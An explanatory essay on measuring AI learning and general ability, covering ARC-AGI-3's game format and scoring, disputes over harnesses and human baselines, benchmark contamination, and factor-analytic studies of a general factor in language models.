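For about five years, the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 exposed a weakness in AI systems that tests of skill had missed. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more data kept improving their scores on other benchmarks, but according to *ARC-AGI-3* it did little for their scores on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle while working on it, and the breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before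 answering.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and more complicated rules. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. The best competition entry that year solved 24%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles, which developers can generate by the millions. The format also doesn't test whether a solver can decide what to find out next, which is usually part of learning, because everything the solver needs is visible from the start.

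### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to try actions, watch what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

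The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that the games would rely only on core knowledge. They also tried to make every game different from the others. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned.

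ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The last two sets are harder than the public one and use many different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help only a little.

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had never seen the game and got one attempt, though they could restart a level. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. They were paid for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

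### The scoring rule

ARC Prize counts how many actions a system needs to finish each level and compares that with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The score for a level is

(human actions / system's actions)²

A system that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that never finishes gets nothing. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

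A quick system might finish the first three levels in exactly as many actions as a human and then get stuck, while a slow one might finish all five in twice as many actions as a human.

Quick: (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%

Slow: (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) × 0.25 / 15 = 25%

The slow system worked out the whole game but scores lower than the quick one. To score higher, it would have to finish in less than about 1.58 times the human number of actions. Without the square, it would have scored 50% and beaten the quick system. The choice of exponent therefore determines how much speed counts relative to completion, much like the choice of time horizon for a learning curve. ARC Prize chose the square to separate systems close to human efficiency from those well below it. That makes sense for a measure of learning speed, but someone who needs a job finished would probably prefer the slow system.

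The balance also depends on the length of the game. The public games have six to ten levels. Finishing the first three levels at human speed is worth 29% in a six-level game and 11% in a ten-level one.

In official tests, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A level finished right at the limit scores 4%, and a system that would have finished with more actions gets nothing for that level.

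### The cap and the baseline

The paper's text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula limits the ratio of actions to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows about 132%. ARC Prize's documentation also gives 115%.

The difference is small but can change a result. Imagine a system that finishes four levels of a five-level game with half the human number of actions and the last level with 25% more than the human number. Its score for the last level is 64%. With a maximum of 115%, its game score is

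(10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.64) / 15 = 98%

With a maximum of 132%, the sum is about 110%, but a separate limit on the game score reduces it to 100%. That second limit stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the easy ones. A system that finishes four levels out of five can score at most 66.7%, however few actions it uses.

The human baseline has also changed since launch, when it was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions unreachable, so a strict baseline partly measured luck. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that excellent play on the other levels could make up for one poor level. Together the changes raised scores by about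 half a percentage point.

The median covers only the players who finished the level. If an even number finished, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players, so with four finishers the baseline is the third-best.

### How good is the human baseline?

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. Most testers did much worse than 100%. In its figures for the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who played another did.

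The commenter momom2 calls the launch comparison, with people at 100% and AI below 1%, "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The commenter objects that people who fail a level drop out of the baseline, while a model that fails gets zero. The cap also hides any system much better than people.

The first complaint is right about the headline comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A fairer comparison at launch would have been roughly 48% against less than 1%, still a very large gap. The choice of baseline matters more now that models score in the middle of the range. A system that scores 60% is below ARC Prize's human level but probably above the average tester.

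### Winning a level without learning the game

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, with 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. These models could already write software and solve hard mathematical problems, but those skills had not given them the ability to learn a simple game.

The next two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better on ARC-AGI-3, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff used AI tools to compare 160 recorded games with written solutions, then checked the findings by hand.

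The models' most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus discovered by its fourth move that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted moves testing the wrong ideas.

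A third kind of failure bears directly on the difference between skill and learning. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, so anyone who looked only at that level would have counted this as a success. But the second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and Opus kept acting on its mistaken theory and never recovered.

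### From 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the one that kept its reasoning.

The second result is better than human by ARC Prize's measure. ARC Prize compared Astra's action counts with the human baseline on each level of a closely related run, which used the same harness and scored 98.6%. Astra took fewer actions on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average.

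Its notes suggest that it did this by building a world model. It recorded objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", describes a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms in the game. A few months earlier, Opus 4.7 had noticed useful facts but failed to use them.

Several models have since come close to the maximum. The table shows each model's score on the standard harness and the highest score ARC Prize lists for it. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

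| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and slightly behind it in the second.

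### Does a model's memory count?

The argument about harnesses began in July, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness kept the model's past moves and short notes about them, but the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

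OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long record instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI pointed out that it uses these settings in its own products.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it gives every model the same conditions to make comparisons fair. It also had evidence that a harness can contain a good deal of its designers' intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. In a variant of one game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game but was useless in the second.

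This objection is strong against a harness built for particular games, but much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about games and apply to any long task. Reasoning that a system keeps as it works should count as part of the system. The people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and erasing a person's thoughts after every move would be a poor way to measure how fast they learn.

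The standard harness is still useful because it measures how well a model learns when it has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize has reported both results since September. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

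ARC Prize also tested Astra with different amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's settings, the amount of reasoning makes little difference. Even the run with no extra reasoning beats the best standard run by 34 points. The model in that run presumably has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from keeping a better record of the game. Keeping that record seems to matter more for learning these games than reasoning at length before each move.

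Some systems keep everything they learn outside the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on a free Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The entry plays short bursts of moves to test ideas about a game, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code to files, while the model itself doesn't change. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics card.

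The score partly reflects the work of the designer, who built the entry for this contest. The score is therefore better evidence about the whole system than about how quickly the underlying model would learn something else. In a similar case, ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had neither a computer nor a notepad, so that result isn't comparable with theirs.

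### Good at puzzles, poor at games

If measuring learning only repeated what other tests show, models with similar scores on the grid puzzles would have similar scores on the games. ARC Prize's results for 2026 include some large exceptions:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
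| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small differ by two points on the puzzles but by 70 on the games. GPT-5.6 has the best puzzle score in the table and one of the worst game scores. So a model can be good at finding a rule in examples that someone else has chosen but poor at finding one when it has to gather the evidence itself.

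Part of the gap may be due to memory. A puzzle fits into one request, while a game can take hundreds of moves, and GPT-5.6's score on the public games nearly tripled when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize's table doesn't give the harness for each score, so harnesses may account for some of the differences between models. But even 38.3% on the easier public games is far below 92.5%, so memory doesn't explain the whole gap.

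The scoring rule also exaggerates the gap. In a five-level game, a system that finishes only the first level, at human speed, scores 6.7%, while one that finishes every level but takes four times as many actions as a human scores 6.3%. A score of 5.8% could therefore mean that a system has barely started to learn the games, that it has learned them fully but slowly, or a mixture of the two. ARC Prize should publish the share of levels completed next to the main score.

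### Does counting actions add anything?

Giving a system an unfamiliar game does not by itself measure how quickly it learns. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected the number of actions to still distinguish machines from people, because machines would need much more trial and error even when they succeeded. This is still true of systems that search blindly. The winner of a preview competition in 2025 used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the image, and scored 12.58%.

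ARC Prize found that the leading language models, by contrast, either fail to understand a game or understand it and generally play about as efficiently as people. For these models, counting finished levels would give much the same picture as the more elaborate score. At present, testers seem to learn more from the novelty of the games than from the speed measurement.

The number of actions isn't a pure measure of learning speed either, because it includes the moves needed to carry out the solution. Suppose someone who already knows a level can finish it in 20 actions. A first-time player takes 50, so 30 are due to exploration and mistakes. A model takes 25, so only 5 are. The model uses half as many actions in total but only a sixth as many to learn the level. A model that understood the game immediately but planned a clumsy route could also look like a slow learner. ARC Prize has estimated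 the fewest possible actions for its games. Subtracting them would give a better measure of learning, although the result would still include extra moves caused by clumsy planning.

The measure also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's run on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Astra learns from fewer moves than a typical player but needs far more money to do so. Which one learns more efficiently again depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or in money.

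### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. ARC Prize's games are small and have a definite way to win. Their rules are fixed, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A new manager in a failing company faces a larger problem, in which the rules change, other people react, and it may not be clear what success would be.

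Success at 55 games could never have shown that a system can learn everything people can, as ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires. It does remove one of the clearest examples of something people could learn and machines couldn't. The caution could still look like an excuse for raising the standard, because ARC Prize replaces each benchmark once machines have passed it, to keep measuring what it describes as the remaining gap between AI and people. According to Faisal, the next benchmark is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

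Practice is another reason for caution. Developers couldn't see the private games, but they have known the format since launch and can build similar games for training. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and suggests that the company may have trained the model in exploring and testing rules. Opus 5 was far ahead of earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Some of its progress on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be skill at that kind of game. If it learned from that training to explore and test ideas in general, it should also do better on unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like these games.

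### Learning without a goal

A game that can be won doesn't fully separate understanding from success, since an agent can finish a level with the wrong theory, as Opus 4.7 did. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen, Naim et al., 2025) addresses this with WorldTest, a two-part protocol. The agent first explores an environment with no reward or goal. It then faces a task it didn't know about while exploring, set in a related environment.

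The benchmark has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in all. The agent must fill in a hidden part of a sequence of events, plan a way to a given goal, and notice when the rules have changed. An agent that had memorised a winning routine would have trouble with all three tasks, because each requires knowledge of how the world works. The design also allows for Chen's point that predicting and acting are separate abilities, since testers can score each on its own.

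The 517 people who took part did better than the three leading models tested. More computing power helped the models in only some of the worlds. These models are older than any that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so the result is out of date as a comparison between people and machines, but the method is still valuable. If a current model did as well on WorldTest as it does on ARC-AGI-3, that would be good evidence that it understands the games it wins.

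## Do machines have one general ability or several?

A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark tends to beat them on most others, although in unusual cases two models with similar scores on grid puzzles can be 70 points apart on unfamiliar games. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Because of these correlations, Epoch and others summarise each model in a single number, though it is less clear whether that number describes anything inside the machine.

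### What a factor is

Spearman explained the correlations between people's test scores by dividing each score into two parts. One part comes from a general factor, g, which all the tests share, and the other is specific to the test:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + specific part

Here λᵢ is the test's loading, which is its correlation with g when all the quantities are standardized. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Twelve tests have 66 pairwise correlations, and Spearman's model has to reproduce them all from 12 loadings.

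Squaring a test's loading on g gives the share of that test's variance (the spread of its scores) that g accounts for. Averaging these squares across all the tests gives g's share of the variance in the whole set, typically 40–50% in people.

### A cause or a summary

Factor analysis can find g without showing what it is. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare two possibilities. People may differ in some general capacity that affects all their scores, as temperature affects the readings of several thermometers. Or g may only summarise scores that rise and fall together, as an economic index summarises figures without causing them. Psychologists have looked for a general capacity for a century, in working memory and mental speed among other places, and still don't agree on what it is.

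If g is more like an index, something else must explain the correlations between tests. One possible explanation is that every test draws on many small mental processes, and that any two tests share some of them. If two tests each use ten equally important, unrelated processes and have five in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5. Critics object that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, and that some very narrow tests load highly on g.

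Another candidate is mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and reasoning helps a child guess what new words mean. Van der Maas and colleagues describe this with an equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

The level of ability i is xᵢ, its growth rate is aᵢ, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when

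xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose there are only two abilities, and each adds a quarter of its own level to the other. Even if the limits K₁ and K₂ vary independently from person to person, and by equal amounts, the final levels will correlate at

2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²) = 0.47

This correlation is close to the average between human mental tests, and it arises here without any common cause. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that g is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and a colleague dispute this.

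When the interactions between abilities (the M's) are all equally strong, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Correlations alone therefore can't show that g is a cause, in people or in machines.

### 591 language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in machines. They downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as arithmetic, history, medicine and common sense. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

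The general factor is stronger in models than in people, but part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had more than a thousand questions, and models don't get tired, so the scores contained little random error. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. Three sets of knowledge questions also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test counted three times.

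No test covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and Ilić and Gignac admit that none was a good measure of fluid reasoning. They call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Gignac had argued elsewhere that language models show achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training, but he and Ilić leave open whether the factor reflects achievement or intelligence. Achievement is the safer interpretation, because a factor drawn mostly from tests of school and professional knowledge can't show how well a model would handle something new.

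### How five tests give 90%

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main result is based on the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, then the next best sum, and so on. The variance that each sum captures is its eigenvalue. On a standard scale each test has a variance of 1, so five tests have 5 between them. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, and

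4.50 / 5 = 90%

If every pair of tests had the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 4r, so an eigenvalue of 4.50 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. If the tests were unrelated, all five eigenvalues would be 1 and the first component would explain 20% of the variance.

The eigenvalues also give an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

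5² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) ≈ 1.2

This number would be 1 if a single component captured all the variation in scores and 5 if the tests were unrelated. On these five benchmarks, the models differ almost entirely along one dimension.

### Did the general factor decline?

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods, using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | First component |
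|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, developers built their models the same way until early 2024 and then began to specialise, for instance with models that reason at length before answering.

Four models are far too few to show this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period to make the tests unrelated, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a result more often. Krakauer accepts that the last figure is only descriptive. None of the seven analyses with enough models to test found a second component larger than chance would produce.

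The drop from 92% to 80% is based on 15 models and could be a ceiling effect. Once most models score close to 100% on a test, the remaining differences are largely noise, so correlations between tests fall even if the models aren't specialising.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. With five equally weighted tests and no trade-offs between abilities, the expected average is −0.25, because a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. The negative average therefore doesn't by itself show the hidden trade-offs that Krakauer sees in it. Some pairs are much further from zero, such as school arithmetic and graduate science at −0.80, and those may reflect real specialisation.

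### Newer models are better at everything

Epoch AI notes that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

Krakauer's figures show how large the effect can be. Release date accounts for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic and 72% in graduate science. If nothing else connected the two tests, they would still correlate at

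√(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58

When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. Progress over time therefore inflates the general factor but does not fully explain it.

Differences in model size also account for some of the correlation between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 19 tasks from one reasoning benchmark and found that controlling for model size reduced their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also proposed a statistical model that takes size into account. It produced two large factors, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor explaining 72%. However, changing the scale of the scores and ignoring size produced almost the same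 split, so the number of large factors depends partly on how the analyst treats the data.

Two other influences are harder to control for. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, and they try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Either could make abilities rise together even if nothing inside a model connects them.

### Larger samples

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 complete sets of scores from 89 models on 12 benchmarks, taken from a July 2026 leaderboard. The first component captured 79% of the variance, and no second factor was larger than chance would produce. Adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no drop.

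Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors lost this advantage under a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. A single number therefore explains most of the differences between models on these benchmarks, and the extra factors add at most a little.

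*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The paper concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing and argues for testing more distinct, basic abilities. A large factor may mean that the models have one main ability or that people keep writing similar tests.

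Total scores can also hide structure in the individual answers. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models and compared six possible structures. It favours a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and rejects a single-factor account. Scores on the general factor rise with model size. How well a model follows instructions, beyond what the general factor predicts, depends mainly on how developers tune it. Some of the tuning that improves instruction-following is associated with worse results on a test of "soft" reasoning.

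They also ranked the models by the general factor alone. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did, so a single number can separate strong models from weak ones but is a poor way to choose among the best.

### One ability, or work on everything at once

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on apparently unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

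Epoch's first component captured about half the variance in a set of newer benchmarks. A much weaker second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because they were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch sees this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models' mathematics didn't improve to match. The large sums developers spend on specialised training data are better evidence, though training on that data could also improve other abilities.

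Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they can't have been trained for. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a test when it launched, and models that could solve hard mathematical problems scored below 1% on it. This is some evidence against a purely deep view, in which a single underlying ability explains performance across tasks. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, acknowledges that one model may be better at programming and another at tasks that combine text with images.

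### A general factor without a general machine

Suppose three programs score 10, 20 and 30 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 in cooking. The scores in the two subjects correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variance, yet none of the three can cook. Three other programs score 95, 96 and 97 in mathematics and 96, 95 and 96 in cooking. Their scores in the two subjects have zero correlation, although all three are excellent at both.

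Correlations show whether models that do better on one test also do better on another, not how high the scores are. If every model scores zero on long-term memory, the scores don't vary, so the analysis can't detect memory as an ability. To find that gap, testers have to look at the abilities of one system at a time, as the CHC-based score and the 2021 generality metric do.

Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal by Gignac and a colleague to use "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of positive correlations rather than for a human level of ability. This matches how psychologists use "general intelligence", but it makes AGI a property of a population. A collection of weak models could have it, and its presence would not show whether any particular machine is generally intelligent.

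The same gap exists in people. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave 101 young adults nine tasks on about 100 days each. They checked whether each person's scores on the different tasks rose and fell together across days. The general factor was much less prominent within individuals than between them, and the pattern varied from person to person. One likely reason is that some causes of the differences between people, such as genes, don't change from day to day.

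In a comparable experiment on a machine, researchers could train one model further on mathematics alone, for example, and then retest its other abilities, such as vision and planning. If everything improved, that would be evidence of a shared ability inside that model, which a leaderboard can't provide.

### People and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky argues that g is the wrong thing to study to understand general intelligence. The ability to learn many kinds of things separates people from chimpanzees, but almost everyone has it, so it contributes little to the differences between people that psychologists analyse. Similarly, studying why some pigeons fly faster than others won't explain much about how birds stay in the air. Yudkowsky accepts that g is some evidence for a general ability, but thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is much stronger.

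If Yudkowsky is right, factor analysis could miss what matters most in machines, because an ability that all current models share, or all lack, has no effect on the correlations between their scores. His argument also affects whether to subtract the trend of improvement over time from those scores. A customer choosing between two current models should ignore the trend, because both models have benefited from it. But someone who wants to know what changed between the models of 2019 and those of 2026 has a question closer to Yudkowsky's, and subtracting the trend would remove most of what they want to explain.

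## Does a test score mean the same for a machine as for a person?

Scores on different tests can correlate in machines, as they do in people, even if the tests measure different abilities in each. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its users think it measures. For example, a mathematics exam written in English measures mathematical ability in fluent readers, but it partly measures English in people who are still learning the language.

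Validity depends on who takes the test and what the tester concludes from the result. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) takes this view from educational testing, where researchers ask whether a particular conclusion from a score is valid, not whether the test is valid in general.

### Equal scores and equal ability

To compare people with machines, a test needs measurement invariance. This means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to:

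P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Psychologists often assume that scores follow a straight line:

score = τ + λ × ability + error

Here τ (tau) is the score of someone whose ability is zero, and λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. If either number differs between people and machines, the same score can reflect different amounts of ability.

In a digit-span test, the tester reads out a list of digits and the test-taker repeats them from memory. Most adults can manage about seven. People with more working memory can repeat longer lists, so λ, the score's loading on working memory, is well above zero for people. A language model receives the digits as text that is still available when it answers, so it can repeat 200 digits by copying them, as a person could from a sheet of paper. Models with good and poor working memory can all do this, so λ is close to zero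 for models.

A better test would make the model keep track of something the text never states. For instance, the tester could describe forty swaps between three cups and ask where the ball is, without letting the model write anything down first. The CHC-based score goes some way towards this by including a task in which the model must give a list in reverse after the list has been changed.

Tests can also underestimate machines. Language models don't receive text as individual letters, so counting how often a letter appears in a word is harder for them than for a child.

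Testers can look for unfair questions by comparing people and models that did equally well on the rest of the test. If 80% of these people get a question right and only 20% of these models do, the question probably depends on something besides the ability being tested. Because this check uses the rest of the test as the standard, no question will stand out if they all favour machines for the same reason, as in a test made up entirely of digit lists.

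### Giving human questionnaires to models

Tests of attitudes provide some of the most direct evidence. Reynolds describes a 2026 study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists designed for people, then compared the answers with the models' behaviour on matched tasks.

Ranking the models by their questionnaire answers did not reproduce their ranking by behaviour, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Yet the questionnaires had seemed to work, because the models' answers were moderately stable when the wording changed and the scores correlated as theories about people predict. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, and valuing fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.37.

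A plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing which opinions go together, and can reproduce the pattern without acting on it. The result doesn't carry over fully to ability tests, because a model can't solve an equation just by knowing what sort of person would solve it. But it does show that a model's scores can correlate in the expected way and still predict its behavior poorly.

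Nobody has shown that the abilities of machines divide along the same lines as those of people. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 models, but Reynolds notes that the four narrower factors beneath it had no clear interpretation. A list of human abilities can still help testers cover varied material.

### Contamination

A score can also lose its meaning when a system's training data contains test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination.

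The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the model's reasoning still included the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and matched 6 with magenta. Even a model that knew the ten colours but guessed their numbers would get both right about one time in 90.

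This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC material, but not that it had seen the private puzzles, because many ARC puzzles have been public since 2019. The evidence also doesn't show how much the familiarity raised the score.

A harder problem arises when the training data contains a huge number of items similar to those in the test, but none of the test items themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could produce such data. A model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, until almost any private puzzle resembles one that the model has practised. ARC Prize believes that this has happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it.

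Such practice isn't necessarily cheating. Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, compares it to students preparing for a Mathematical Olympiad with problems from past years, who learn real mathematics rather than memorise the answers. But the practice changes what the score means. The score mostly reflects fluid intelligence in a person who has never seen a grid puzzle, but the same answers from a model that has practised on a million of them could mostly reflect crystallized intelligence.

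### Which defences work

Keeping a test private prevents models from memorising its answers, but does little to stop them from raising their scores by training on masses of similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore concludes that private tests must differ in kind from any public examples.

Testers can also write questions about recent events. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test using flaws from the previous three months. This rules out memorised answers if the model's training ended before the flaws became public, but the kind of task remains familiar.

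A new test format protects against practice better than new private questions in a familiar format. GPT-5.6 scored low on ARC's unfamiliar games, which revealed a weakness that another private set of grid puzzles would probably have missed. The protection lasts only until developers know the format and can practise it.

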